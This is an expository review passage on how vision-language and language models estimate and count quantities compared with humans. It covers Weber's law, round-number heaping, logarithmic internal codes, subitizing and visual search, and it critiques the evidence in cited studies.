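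The kind of object also affected the models' estimates more than it should if they used an abstract sense of number. In the 2025 results, GPT-4V overestimated dots but showed no consistent bias for anything else. Gemini underestimated apples, people, butterflies and dots and overestimated the clip art. Humans show similar response patterns whatever the objects are.

A person can give different answers to the same display on different occasions, but a VLM that always outputs its highest-scoring token gives the same answer every time. All the spread in such a model's answers comes from differences between pictures, so its coefficient of variation partly measures how varied the experimenter made the displays.

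### Answers heaped on favourite numbers

ViLT and BLIP-2 often answered 4 or 6 whatever the picture showed, and Fu and colleagues saw similar repetition in the weaker of the seven open models they tested. Some later models also repeat answers, but with larger sets. *How AI Counts Things* reports tests of several commercial models on pictures of dots. With its reasoning mode off, xAI's Grok answered "twenty-five" for every picture that had between 24 and 31 dots. Gemini and Llama also repeated certain values, but moved between them in shorter steps. When Grok could reason in text first, its answers began to follow the true number, though it still gave certain values more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also reasoning first, gave the exact number on every trial.

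People also favour round numbers, which *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* treats as an established tendency in numerical estimation. *How AI Counts Things* cites experiments by Solstad and colleagues (2026) in which people talked through their estimates of dot displays. One participant complained of being unable to get away from a first guess of 34. Since 34 is not a round number, this person was anchoring on an early guess rather than rounding. Grok's tendency to answer 25 could reflect either rounding or anchoring.

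Even when a language model favours round numbers as people do, the cause may differ. A person who says "about thirty" may be signalling that the number is approximate. The model could have learned the preference from its training text without having any rough magnitude to round. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reports spikes in the frequency of number words at multiples of ten and, to a lesser extent, of five.

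Heaping can hide Weber's law in an observer that obeys it. Suppose someone perceives number with a w of 0.15 and then rounds to the nearest five. At 40 dots the rounding hardly matters, and the coefficient of variation stays at about 0.15. At 12 dots, most answers are 10 and most of the rest are 15, which raises the coefficient to 0.21. Heaping can also make a model look precise. Grok gave the same answer every time it was shown 28 dots, so its coefficient of variation was zero, but it also gave that answer every time it was shown 24.

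The comparison task avoids much of this problem because a model can say whether the left or right side has more dots without producing a number word. If the model has a graded magnitude and the heaping arises only when it puts that magnitude into words, its comparisons should still depend smoothly on the ratio between the two quantities. If it confuses 24 with 31 in comparisons too, the information is lost before the model puts the magnitude into words.

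### Compressed codes for written numbers

Researchers have also looked for a logarithmic scale inside the models, mostly in language models that read numerals. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models short prompts that ended in a number to be copied, and recorded the internal vector at the point where the model was about to write it. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors varied most, and measured how the groups were spaced along it. Their index is 10 if the spacing is linear, 1 if it is logarithmic, and below 1 if the compression is stronger than logarithmic.

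The six models scored between 0.54 and 1.33, close to logarithmic. But random strings of letters, matched to the numbers in length, scored between 0.16 and 1.21, so compressed spacing can appear where there is no magnitude to represent. The single direction did capture more of the variation for numbers than for letters. The result also depends on the method. With a technique that finds the direction most closely related to the numbers' actual values, scores ranged from 1.15 to nearly 15.

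Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that such conflicts come from asking different questions. A logarithmic curve looks straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can succeed even if the whole scale is compressed. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distances between their vectors in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Logarithmic distances fitted better than linear ones at all sixteen of the later layers in both models. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic distances explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for linear distances.

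If this geometry caused Weber-like errors, two models that share it should make similar errors. Cacioli asked Llama and Mistral which of two quantities was larger, using wordings such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio, with an estimated Weber fraction of 0.20, inside the human range. Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference, with a Weber fraction of 0.53. Both models also had logarithmic codes for durations and distances, yet performed at chance when asked to compare them. These came in mixed units, so the models may have failed at the conversion.

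Even Llama's result is less humanlike than its Weber fraction suggests. Its accuracy was 75% when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. An observer with a w of 0.20 would score 57% and 99.9%. Llama did better than such an observer on the hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones, so a single Weber fraction describes its behaviour poorly.

Cacioli then changed Llama's activations to test whether the model uses magnitude to compare. At layer 5, moving them along the direction for magnitude shifted the model's choices about four times as much as moving them in random directions, though the shift was small, under three percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than for random directions. The intervention tested only one direction per layer, so later layers may use magnitude in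 a way that it missed.

Language models that count items in text offer a closer parallel to counting dots, since the number does not appear in the prompt. Bai and Mehrotra found that the states for neighbouring high counts crowd together. They also suppressed some of the feed-forward steps in the late layers of two models, which raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low counts. This could not have worked if crowding had already destroyed the information about the count. Ait Hou and colleagues tried a similar intervention on lists. It corrected 20% to 25% of failures in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma, so late feed-forward steps are not a general explanation for the failures.

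Errors depend on the scatter of the internal states as well as their spacing, so a researcher has to measure both to predict Weber-like errors from a code. To show that the code causes the errors, the researcher also has to change the spacing and see whether the errors change too.

### Codes for seen quantity

AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli studied numbers that the model reads as text. The numeral "47" specifies its value exactly, so reading it involves none of the uncertainty of looking at 47 dots. A VLM that counts dots needs to represent both the quantity in the picture and the number word, and one representation can be compressed when the other is not. Image generators sometimes confuse the two. When Testolin and colleagues asked for a certain number of dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 occasionally drew the wrong number, arranged in the shape of the numeral.

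Researchers can study how networks represent the number of objects in an image without using number words. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) uses networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. It estimates a Weber fraction from how well the frozen networks' internal vectors distinguish one number of objects from another. The formula assumes a logarithmic scale with constant noise, so the estimate measures how precisely the networks encode number but does not test whether the code is logarithmic.

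In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society), Rivière, Jones and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, compared four image encoders trained only to classify images with five from CLIP models, which were trained to match images with captions. They gave each encoder pairs of pictures showing either 1 to 32 rectangles or 7 to 28 dots, then measured how similar the two resulting vectors were, controlling statistically for differences in total area.

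Pairs with the same number of objects had vectors that were more similar by 0.016 (the maximum similarity is 1), and similarity fell by about 0.002 for each object by which a pair differed. Both effects were stronger in later layers. The CLIP encoders were slightly more sensitive to number than the others, which would fit the idea that learning number words sharpens the perception of quantity. But they had also trained on about two billion captioned images, while the others had trained on 14 million images. The researchers point out that the CLIP encoders were not more sensitive to area, which they might have been if the amount of data fully explained the difference.

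These results show that an image encoder's vectors carry graded information about number before any language model processes them. They do not show whether the scale is compressed, because the analysis used the absolute difference between two numbers rather than their ratio. The dot pictures could be used to test for compression, since they include sets of 7, 14 and 28. On a logarithmic scale, 7 and 14 should be as far apart as 14 and 28, while on a linear scale the second pair should be twice as far apart as the first.

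## Exact answers up to about four

People rarely get the number of dots wrong when they can look for as long as they like, so psychologists measure how long they take to name the number. According to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, each extra dot up to about four adds 50 to 80 milliseconds, and each dot after that adds 250 to 350.

Psychologists disagree about where the steep part begins. As *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* recounts, Kaufman and colleagues coined the word "subitizing" in 1949 and put its limit at six items, but Mandler and Shebo later put it at three. Trick and Pylyshyn argued in 1994 for three or four. Some of the disagreement comes from how the limit is measured. One common procedure fits an S-shaped curve to the errors or response times and takes its steepest point as the limit, which tends to give a higher number than other procedures.

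Response times rise steeply beyond about four items because people count. If they name smaller sets by ordinary estimation, the bend in the curve marks only the point where estimates become too imprecise to trust and people switch to counting.

### Whether estimation noise is enough

This explanation makes a prediction about accuracy when people have no time to count. Suppose the internal value for n dots has a standard deviation of w × n, as in the standard model of comparison, and the observer rounds it to the nearest whole number. The answer is right when the noise is smaller than half a dot, so

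exact accuracy = 2Φ(0.5 / (w × n)) − 1

With w at 0.15, this gives about 90% correct answers for two dots, 73% for three, 60% for four and 26% for ten. People are close to perfect at four. To reach 99% at four, an observer would need a w just under 0.05, but would then be right 70% of the time at ten, with no sudden drop in between. Ordinary estimation noise therefore predicts far more errors on small sets than people make.

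*Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, 2008) tested the prediction on eighteen adults. They named sets of 1 to 8 dots in one task and sets of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 in the other, knowing that no other numbers would appear. Under Weber's law, 20 is as easy to tell from 10 and 30 as 2 is from 1 and 3, so the tasks should be equally hard. To prevent counting, a flickering pattern replaced the dots after a brief view, and people had one second to answer. They saw labelled examples beforehand and learned the right answer after every mistake.

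Revkin and colleagues also measured each person's noise in a comparison task, where the average Weber fraction was 0.18. An observer with that much noise on a logarithmic scale, and the best possible boundaries between answers, would be wrong about 41% of the time with either 1 to 8 dots or 10 to 80. People were wrong 21% of the time in the first range and 51% in the second. They made almost no errors with 1 to 4 dots but many with 20 and 30. The scatter of their answers jumped between 4 and 5 dots but not between 40 and 50.

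People have been saying how many items are in small sets all their lives but rarely need to do so for thirty dots, so practice may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Practice doesn't explain the jump at five well, because five dots are familiar too.

Another result that Revkin and colleagues take as evidence of two systems is less convincing. People who were better at comparing large sets did not have a larger subitizing range (the correlation was −0.03). But the range varied so little among the seventeen participants (mean 4.38, standard deviation 0.25) that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

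Small numbers sometimes follow Weber's law. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* cites the key-pressing experiment of Cordes and colleagues as evidence that the approximate number system also covers small numbers. Revkin and colleagues accept that both systems may handle small numbers and that the task may determine which one people use. Cordes's participants worked from a numeral and did not see a set of objects. Attention may matter too. In *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources* (2010), people judged sets of dots while doing a second task, and the paper concluded that only subitizing depends on attention. According to *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*, several experiments have found that people estimate even when there are very few items.

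### A few slots, or a limited amount of information

Trick and Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small number of pointers, each of which attaches to one object before the viewer identifies it. When there are up to about four objects, each gets a pointer and the viewer can name the number at once, but with more, the viewer has to move attention from object to object and count.

The most direct evidence for a separate mechanism comes from recordings of single neurons. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues showed seventeen neurosurgical patients 0 to 9 dots for half a second and asked them whether the number was odd or even. Errors began to rise at about 3.7 dots and response times at about 3.6. Of the 801 neurons recorded in the medial temporal lobe, 121 responded selectively to number, each firing most for one preferred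 number. Neurons that preferred 0, 1, 2 or 3 were all about equally selective, and their firing dropped below its resting rate when other numbers appeared. Among neurons that preferred about 4 or 5 and above, those with larger preferred numbers responded to a wider range, and their firing fell only to its resting rate for numbers outside it. If noise were simply proportional to number, this widening should have begun at 1.

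Kutter and colleagues also searched for the boundary that best divided the numbers into two groups. It fell between 3 and 4 in an analysis of firing rates, and between 4 and 5 when they trained a classifier to identify the number from the neurons' activity. These results are weaker evidence, because a smooth code also has a best boundary. If the chance of confusing two numbers fell in proportion to the distance between them, the best place to divide 1 to 9 would be between 4 and 5 or between 5 and 6.

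By contrast, the brain imaging study *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* found that much the same network of six cortical maps responded whether people viewed 1 to 7 items or 1 to 64. Each map contains many neurons, though, so two mechanisms could share it. The break that Kutter and colleagues found in the medial temporal lobe could have arisen in any of the many stages that visual information passes through before it gets there.

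*Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) derives a similar break without slots. Its theory extends a simpler one from 2020 that deals only with number. The 2020 theory starts from how often people need each number, which falls roughly with the square of the number, so one comes up about 49 times as often as seven. Rarer numbers take more information to identify. Someone who knows only these frequencies needs log₂(1/P(n)) bits to become certain that there are n dots, where P(n) is the fraction of the time that n comes up. This is 2.7 bits for two dots, 3.9 for three, 4.7 for four and 7.4 for ten.

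A brief look supplies only a limited number of bits. If that is enough for certainty, the answer is exact. If not, the observer has to spread belief over several numbers, and the way of doing so that keeps the average squared error smallest is

Q(k | n) ∝ P(k) × exp(−c(n − k)²)

where Q(k | n) is the probability of answering k when there are n dots. The constant c controls how tightly the answers cluster around n, and it is as large as the supply of information allows. Because P(k) favours smaller, more common numbers, the theory also predicts that people will underestimate large sets, as they tend to do.

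In the experiments behind the 2020 version, people's answers implied a limit of about 4.2 bits. The table compares an observer who has that limit to one who has ordinary estimation noise.

| Number of dots | Exact accuracy with noise alone (w = 0.15) | Exact accuracy with 4.2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 92% |
| 5 | 50% | 73% |
| 6 | 42% | 54% |
| 10 | 26% | 21% |

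The two observers are about equally accurate at ten dots but differ greatly in accuracy at three, although the second has no special mechanism for small sets. But the theory only roughly reproduces Weber's law, which predicts a constant coefficient of variation. With 4.2 bits, the coefficient rises from about 0.11 at five dots to 0.19 at ten.

In the 2024 version, the observer tries to remember which squares of a seven-by-seven grid are filled, rather than the number itself, and gets the number from that memory. Four filled squares can be arranged in 211,876 ways and five in about 1.9 million. Larger numbers also come up less often, which further increases the information needed to encode them. Together, these factors mean that an exact memory takes about 22 bits for four squares, 26 for five and 30 for six.

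Cheyette and colleagues used a task that didn't involve judging number to estimate how much information people take in. A hundred people saw a grid briefly, then saw it again with one square changed, and clicked on the square they thought had changed. Their accuracy implied that they took in 17.9 bits after 50 milliseconds, 22.5 after 150 and 28.3 after 450. These amounts should let people remember four squares exactly after 150 milliseconds and five after 450. A second group of a hundred estimated how many squares were filled, and their answers implied almost the same amounts: 19.2, 23.4 and 28.5 bits.

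In a third group that did both tasks, accuracy in one correlated with accuracy in the other at 0.63, about as closely as the two halves of the location task correlated with each other. The correlation was still 0.51 among the better half of the estimators, which suggests that it wasn't only due to some people being more attentive throughout.

Even with four or fewer items, how accurately people name the number depends heavily on how long they see the display. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* measured how long a display had to last for people to name the number correctly 75% of the time. One item took 32 milliseconds, two took 73, three took 110 and four took 209. In a separate estimation task, accuracy stayed at about 80% however long the display lasted. Small sets would depend on time in this way if information accumulated gradually, or if pointers attached to objects one after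 another.

Revkin's experiment therefore rules out noise proportional to number, but not a limit on information. Twenty dots have more locations to remember than two, however easy it is to tell twenty from ten and thirty. In Cheyette and colleagues' model, a change in capacity alters the subitizing range much more than it alters precision on large sets, which could explain the missing correlation between the two.

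Their account still has two systems, and the one that individuates objects provides input to the one that computes number. Their disagreement with Trick and Pylyshyn is therefore narrower, and concerns whether individuation uses a fixed set of pointers or a supply of information that people can spread more thinly over more objects. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* notes that theories of this kind have made successful predictions, though researchers still dispute some of their assumptions.

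### Whether vision-language models subitize

A VLM could have a similar break for either reason. Its architecture might let it individuate only a few objects, or it might have learned to separate small numbers more sharply because they were more common in its training data. There may also be no break, only noise that is too small to cause errors with a few objects.

High accuracy on small sets can't distinguish these possibilities. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) predicts that VLMs, like people, will do best with few objects that don't overlap, but almost any way of arriving at a number would give that result. The four strongest VLMs that Testolin and colleagues tested all had a counting level of four, which looks like the human limit, but smooth noise would produce the same level in any model with a Weber fraction between about 0.10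 and 0.13. Jia and colleagues report counting ranges from 3 to 150 across 2026 models, so the exact range isn't generally limited to about four.

Fu and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested averaged 94.9% correct from 1 to 4 objects, 85.6% from 5 to 20, and 52% from 20 to 100. They describe the result for 1 to 4 as approaching human subitizing. But a Weber fraction of about 0.027 would account for the accuracy from 5 to 20, and with so little noise a model should make almost no errors from 1 to 4. These models got about 5% of those displays wrong, so on average they did slightly worse on small sets than they would if noise were the only source of error. This doesn't rule out subitizing in any particular model, because the average could include one that is much noisier than the rest.

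*Counting Circuits* mainly maps the components that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to count. It also makes the most explicit claim that VLMs subitize, based on two kinds of evidence.

The researchers showed the model a picture and asked whether it contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100. The model said yes to a run of neighbouring values. The run was short and stable for a few umbrellas in plain view, and longer and more erratic for crowded or blurred scenes. The researchers conclude that the model can subitize and estimate much as people do.

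Noise that grows in proportion to the number of objects would produce the same pattern. With a Weber fraction of 0.08, the noise at three objects is about a quarter of an object, so only "three" fits the model's estimate. At fifty objects the noise is four objects, so a range of answers would fit. The harder pictures also differed from the easy ones in blur and overlap, either of which could lengthen the run at any number.

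The other evidence comes from the model's activations. The researchers gave it pictures of black dots and plotted the activations in two dimensions using a method called t-SNE. The activations for blank pictures and for one, two, three and four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped more and more. The paper calls this separation a mechanistic explanation of subitizing.

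A t-SNE plot is a poor guide to whether a code has a break. t-SNE is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, but it does not preserve the distances between clusters, and it can draw clear gaps in data that vary smoothly. A smooth logarithmic code would also look much like the published plot. In such a code with noise of 0.08, the distance between one dot and two is 8.7 times the noise, compared with 3.6 times between three and four, 2.8 between four and five, and 1.3 between nine and ten. Small numbers would therefore form separate clusters and large ones would merge, even without a break at four.

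Another difficulty is that the amount of black in the pictures rose exactly with the number of dots, because every dot was the same size and sat in the centre of its own patch. *Counting Circuits* itself criticises earlier experiments for using images so simple that a linear probe can recover the count with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed them.

The paper reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the number of dots correctly on 76% of pictures with one to ten dots, but it doesn't give accuracy at each number, which is the measurement that revealed the break in people. Noise alone could produce the 76%. A Weber fraction of 0.078 gives that accuracy, an average error of 0.25 and a root-mean-square error of 0.52, all matching the reported values. It also puts 99% of answers within one of the true number, against a reported 96%. But a model that was perfect up to four, right 60% of the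 time above that and usually off by one when wrong would have nearly the same scores.

The two kinds of model would be easy to tell apart at four dots, where noise of this size predicts 89% accuracy and subitizing predicts almost 100%. The test set had 2,000 pictures. If the numbers were equally common, there were about 200 pictures for each, which is enough to detect the difference.

Results on larger sets from a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, don't settle the question either. It was right on 73% of pictures with 1 to 10 dots, which implies a Weber fraction of about 0.085. Noise alone would then give 30% for 11 to 20 dots and 18% for 21 to 30, but the reported figures are 35% and 10%. So the noise model is only roughly right over the wider range, and the averages still don't show how accuracy changes between four and five dots.

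### A test that could decide

To test whether a VLM subitizes, an experimenter would measure its noise on larger sets and use that to predict its accuracy on sets of one to four. Subitizing would show up as accuracy well above the prediction. The experimenter could estimate the noise by having the model compare two sets, so that a preference for certain number words would not distort the estimate.

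If the best models have a Weber fraction of 0.03, noise alone would cause practically no errors up to four, so no model could do noticeably better. To test these models, the experimenter would have to make the pictures harder to see, for example by lowering the contrast, until errors on large sets corresponded to a Weber fraction of about 0.15. With noise alone, accuracy at four dots would then be 60%. Chance would shift that figure by only three or four percentage points with 200 pictures, so near-perfect accuracy would be easy to distinguish from it. The experimenter could include pictures with one dot and none to check that single dots were still visible.

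Revkin's pair of tasks would also work with a VLM. After seeing labelled examples of each, the model would choose from the numbers 1 to 8 in one task and from the multiples of ten from 10 to 80 in the other. If it has only proportional noise, it should do equally well in both.

A model that passed these tests would have a real advantage on small sets, but the advantage could come from either slots or training. Experimenters can test these explanations because they can control how often a VLM encounters each number, which they can't do with a person. If the model's answers are exact for small numbers because those numbers are common, a model trained on pictures in which seven and eight are the most common numbers should be unusually precise at seven and eight. A model with about four slots should still lose its exactness after four, even with the same training.

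A result in *Counting Circuits* suggests that training can have this kind of effect. After further training on pictures of 1 to 10 objects, with each number equally common, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 95% of new dot pictures in that range and 48% of those with 11 to 20 dots. Proportional noise small enough to give 95% in the first range would give about 62% in the second, so the model lost more accuracy outside its training range than such noise predicts. Before the extra training, its accuracy among the larger sets was already falling faster than proportional noise predicts, so training may not fully explain the drop.

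A researcher could make a similar comparison without t-SNE by measuring the distance between the average states for neighbouring numbers in the full set of activations and dividing it by the scatter around those averages. If the model represents number on a logarithmic scale with constant noise, this ratio should be 22% smaller between four and five than between three and four. A much larger drop would be evidence of a break inside the model, provided the number could not be inferred from the amount of black in the pictures.

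## The cost of adding objects to a scene

People take longer to count a larger set, but adding objects doesn't slow them down in every task. Psychologists have studied this mostly through visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items, called distractors, and says whether it is there. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, and people find it about as quickly among thirty letters as among four. A red T among red Ls and black Ts is harder to find because neither its colour nor its shape is unique, and each extra letter makes the search take longer.

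*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) takes figures for this effect from about 76,000 trials that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2010. When people searched for a combination of features, each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds if the target was present and 25.7 if it was absent. They were right about 98% of the time throughout. Someone who checked items one by one and stopped at the target would check about half of them on average when it was present and all of them when it was absent, so each extra item should add twice as much time when the target is absent. The actual ratio was 2.8, so people don't search in quite this way.

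Counting takes far longer, at 250 to 350 milliseconds per dot. A person counting has to include every item, unlike a person looking for a red T, who can ignore the black letters.

### The binding problem

Treisman and Gelade explained the two kinds of search in 1980. In their theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but it needs attention to combine them into objects, one location at a time. A system that registered only that a scene contained red, green, a square and a circle could not distinguish a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle. Keeping each object's features together is called the binding problem.

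People sometimes combine features from different objects when they have to answer quickly or their attention is overloaded. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of someone who looks at a red circle and a blue square and sees a blue circle and a red square. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

A system could avoid such errors by having a separate representation for every combination of features. With eight colours and eight shapes, it would need 64 representations instead of 16, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red triangles. A system that shares representations between objects needs fewer of them and generalises better, but several objects may use the same ones at once and interfere with each other. Attending to one object at a time prevents the interference but takes longer.

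A VLM processes all the patches of an image in parallel, with no separate step that selects a location. It might therefore make the same mistakes as a person who has no time to look around.

### Search and counting in the models of 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested this idea on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the easy search, the models looked for a green circle among red circles. In the hard one, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half contained the target. A second version of each task used three-dimensional scenes of spheres and cubes.

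All four models were perfect at the easy search, regardless of the number of distractors. On the hard search, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added.

The models also counted sets of 1 to 20 objects. They were very accurate up to five and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied.

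In another task, the models had to describe every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues predicted more errors in scenes with more "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features of these three objects might report a yellow X. The descriptions did contain more errors when there were more triplets.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models must use shared representations, since a model with a separate representation for every combination would show no interference. They also compare the models' limit of about five objects to the limit for people who have no time to count. However, the prompts asked the models to describe each object before answering, so the models were not answering at a glance.

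### Whether the curves reveal shared representations

Accuracy can fall as objects are added even when the task doesn't require combining features. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models and people which quarter of a picture contained the largest circle. All the circles in a picture were the same colour, and all but the target were the same size. When the target was much larger than the rest, people were right 96% of the time and GPT-4o 83%, with no clear decline as circles were added. When it was only slightly larger, people were right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 43%, and both got worse with more circles.

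Noise is enough to explain such a decline. Suppose an observer gets a noisy impression of each circle's size and picks the circle that seems largest. Each added distractor is another circle that could seem larger than the target. If the target seems, on average, three standard deviations of the noise larger than each distractor, the observer will pick it 95% of the time among 4 distractors but only 76% among 49.

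This could explain part of the decline that Campbell and colleagues found, because telling an L from a T requires finer vision than telling green from red. Burden and colleagues have a better comparison. They had GPT-4o look for a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. Either all the digits were one colour, or the target could be identified only by its combination of colour and digit. The correlation between accuracy and the number of distractors was −0.27 with one colour and −0.24 with the combination. Having to combine colour with shape lowered overall accuracy from about 56% to 41%, but did not make accuracy fall faster as distractors were added. Burden and colleagues count even the single-colour search as a binding task, because each digit is a combination of strokes.

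The counting result is even harder to explain by mixed-up features. If a model gives one black circle the colour of another black circle, nothing changes. Illusory conjunctions should therefore not affect counts of identical objects, yet the models counted these worst. The difficulty must be in keeping similar objects apart, which is called individuation. Campbell and colleagues' idea of interference is broad enough to cover this, but then the counting result is not evidence about how models pair colours with shapes, and the scene descriptions are better evidence for that.

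In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues found that giving objects different colours improved the models' counting much more than people's. They used sets of one to eight irregular shapes, either all the same colour or all different. When the shapes were well separated, people were right 98.7% of the time with one colour and 98.5% with several. When the shapes overlapped, people were right 69.9% and 71.8% of the time. The different colours did not make people reliably faster either. The models' accuracy rose from 85% to 91% with separate shapes and from 44% to 62% with overlapping ones.

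This is a real difference between models and people, but the people in this experiment had time to count. Campbell and colleagues compare models with people who don't have time to count, and those people might benefit from varied objects.

Budny and colleagues suggest that different colours help a model refer to each object in the text it generates. But when shapes overlapped, the benefit of colour was 18 percentage points with a short prompt and only slightly more, 20 points, with a prompt to count one object at a time. The colours may have helped mainly by marking where one shape ended and the next began.

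### Looking for binding inside the models

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for shared representations directly. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a single coloured letter at each of 81 positions and averaged the vectors of the patches that contained it. They did this for four letters in four colours and compared the averaged vectors. Letters that shared only colour or only shape had vectors of intermediate similarity. The full pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared representations and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate ones.

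So Campbell and colleagues were right about this model, even though they could not have established their conclusion from their curves alone. It is less clear whether the sharing causes the errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, and they interpret this as interference. But people looking for a red T also attend to red letters, and this makes their search more efficient.

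Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure of how much a set of vectors reveals about which features go together:

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which combinations of features are present in a picture. H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the model's vectors, Z. Huang and colleagues estimate this remaining uncertainty by training probes to predict whether each possible object is present.

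One test of the vision encoder DINOv2-Large used pictures of 18 objects drawn from six colours and six shapes. There were 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects were present. The single vector that summarises the whole image resolved 48.5% of this uncertainty, while the vectors for the separate patches together resolved 92.2%. The language model in a VLM usually receives the patch vectors. If the VLM's encoder is as good as this one, most of the information needed for binding reaches the language model, and mistakes must arise in how the language model uses it.

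The amount of binding information a probe can recover depends on the scene. In pictures of three-dimensional objects, the share it recovered beyond what the features alone implied fell from 59% to 45% as a lower camera angle made the objects hide more of each other. This test used the summary vector and an average of the patch vectors, so it may underestimate the binding information in the separate patches.

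A more basic limitation for counting is that the measure records only whether a red square is present, not how many there are. An encoder could score 100% and still represent two red squares the same way as three, so the measure doesn't test the individuation that counting identical dots requires.

### Whether working step by step helps

If models fail because they process everything at once, they should fail most on the tasks that take people longest. Budny and colleagues found this pattern in three tasks: counting, finding the odd one out among geometric figures, and deciding whether two rotated letters were mirror images. In counting, people's response times and the models' accuracy correlated at −0.97 across set sizes from one to eight. But almost any two quantities that change steadily over that range will correlate this strongly. The result for geometric figures, −0.73 across 37 rules,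 is more informative because the rules don't form a single series.

Budny and colleagues also had models work step by step. They prompted some models to count one object at a time, and tested others that had been trained to reason before answering. OpenAI's o3 could also use tools to crop and rotate the picture. The table gives accuracy on pictures with eight shapes.

| Who counted | One colour, separate | Different colours, separate | One colour, overlapping | Different colours, overlapping |
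|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 94% | 74% | 74% |
| Models, short prompt | 59% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Models, prompt to count one at a time | 71% | 78% | 6% | 18% |
| Reasoning models | 79% | 99% | 9% | 29% |
| o3 with image tools | 100% | 100% | 10% | 28% |

Budny and colleagues take these results as causal evidence that models lack serial processing. The results for separate shapes support this claim, although cropping also enlarges each shape and may help for that reason. With overlapping shapes of one colour, none of the methods brought accuracy above about 10%. The models seem unable to tell the shapes apart, and counting one by one doesn't help if they can't find the individual shapes. People were also slower with overlapping shapes, so their response times may reflect the time it takes to separate the shapes as well as the number of steps they took.

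Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, changed the picture instead. They drew three horizontal lines across it to make four strips and told the model to scan the strips in order. On flat pictures of 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12% to 39% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 6% to 41%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 8.5% to 10.7%. GPT-4o's search also improved. Izadi and colleagues report that written instructions alone were not enough. On photographs, GPT-4o gained six percentage points and Qwen lost nearly two.

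Qwen's gains were uneven. With the lines, it was right 45% of the time for 12 objects, 59% for 16 and 77% for 20, but only 41% for 10, 13% for 14 and 10% for 18. It did best on the multiples of four, and the picture had four strips, so the model may have estimated how many objects were in one strip and multiplied by four. It showed no such pattern with three-dimensional scenes, where its accuracy rose from 9% to 27%, so the pattern on the multiples of four could be a coincidence. GPT-4o's gains were spread more evenly.

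Working through the objects one by one can also change what a model learns. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to look for a target among 50 letters. One version answered immediately, while the other first wrote down the position, shape and colour of the letters in turn. No training picture had more than one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new pictures with one target, but only the version that wrote down positions still succeeded when there were more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the version that answered immediately had probably learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to search.

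Training on search can have broader effects. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with at most 49 distractors. It also improved on pictures with 50 to 99 distractors, and somewhat on finding a T among Ls, but not on searches that combined colour and shape.

Later models do much better. Wick used a search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, much like that of Campbell and colleagues. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50%, which is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it had to answer immediately and 98% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%, or one mistake in 50 pictures. Opus typically wrote about five tokens per picture, too few to go through 32 letters in text.

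The steep decline of 2024 therefore came from a limit of those models rather than from processing an image in parallel, at least with up to 32 letters. This weakens the argument that models need serial attention for this kind of search, although they might still need it for larger or more confusable displays.

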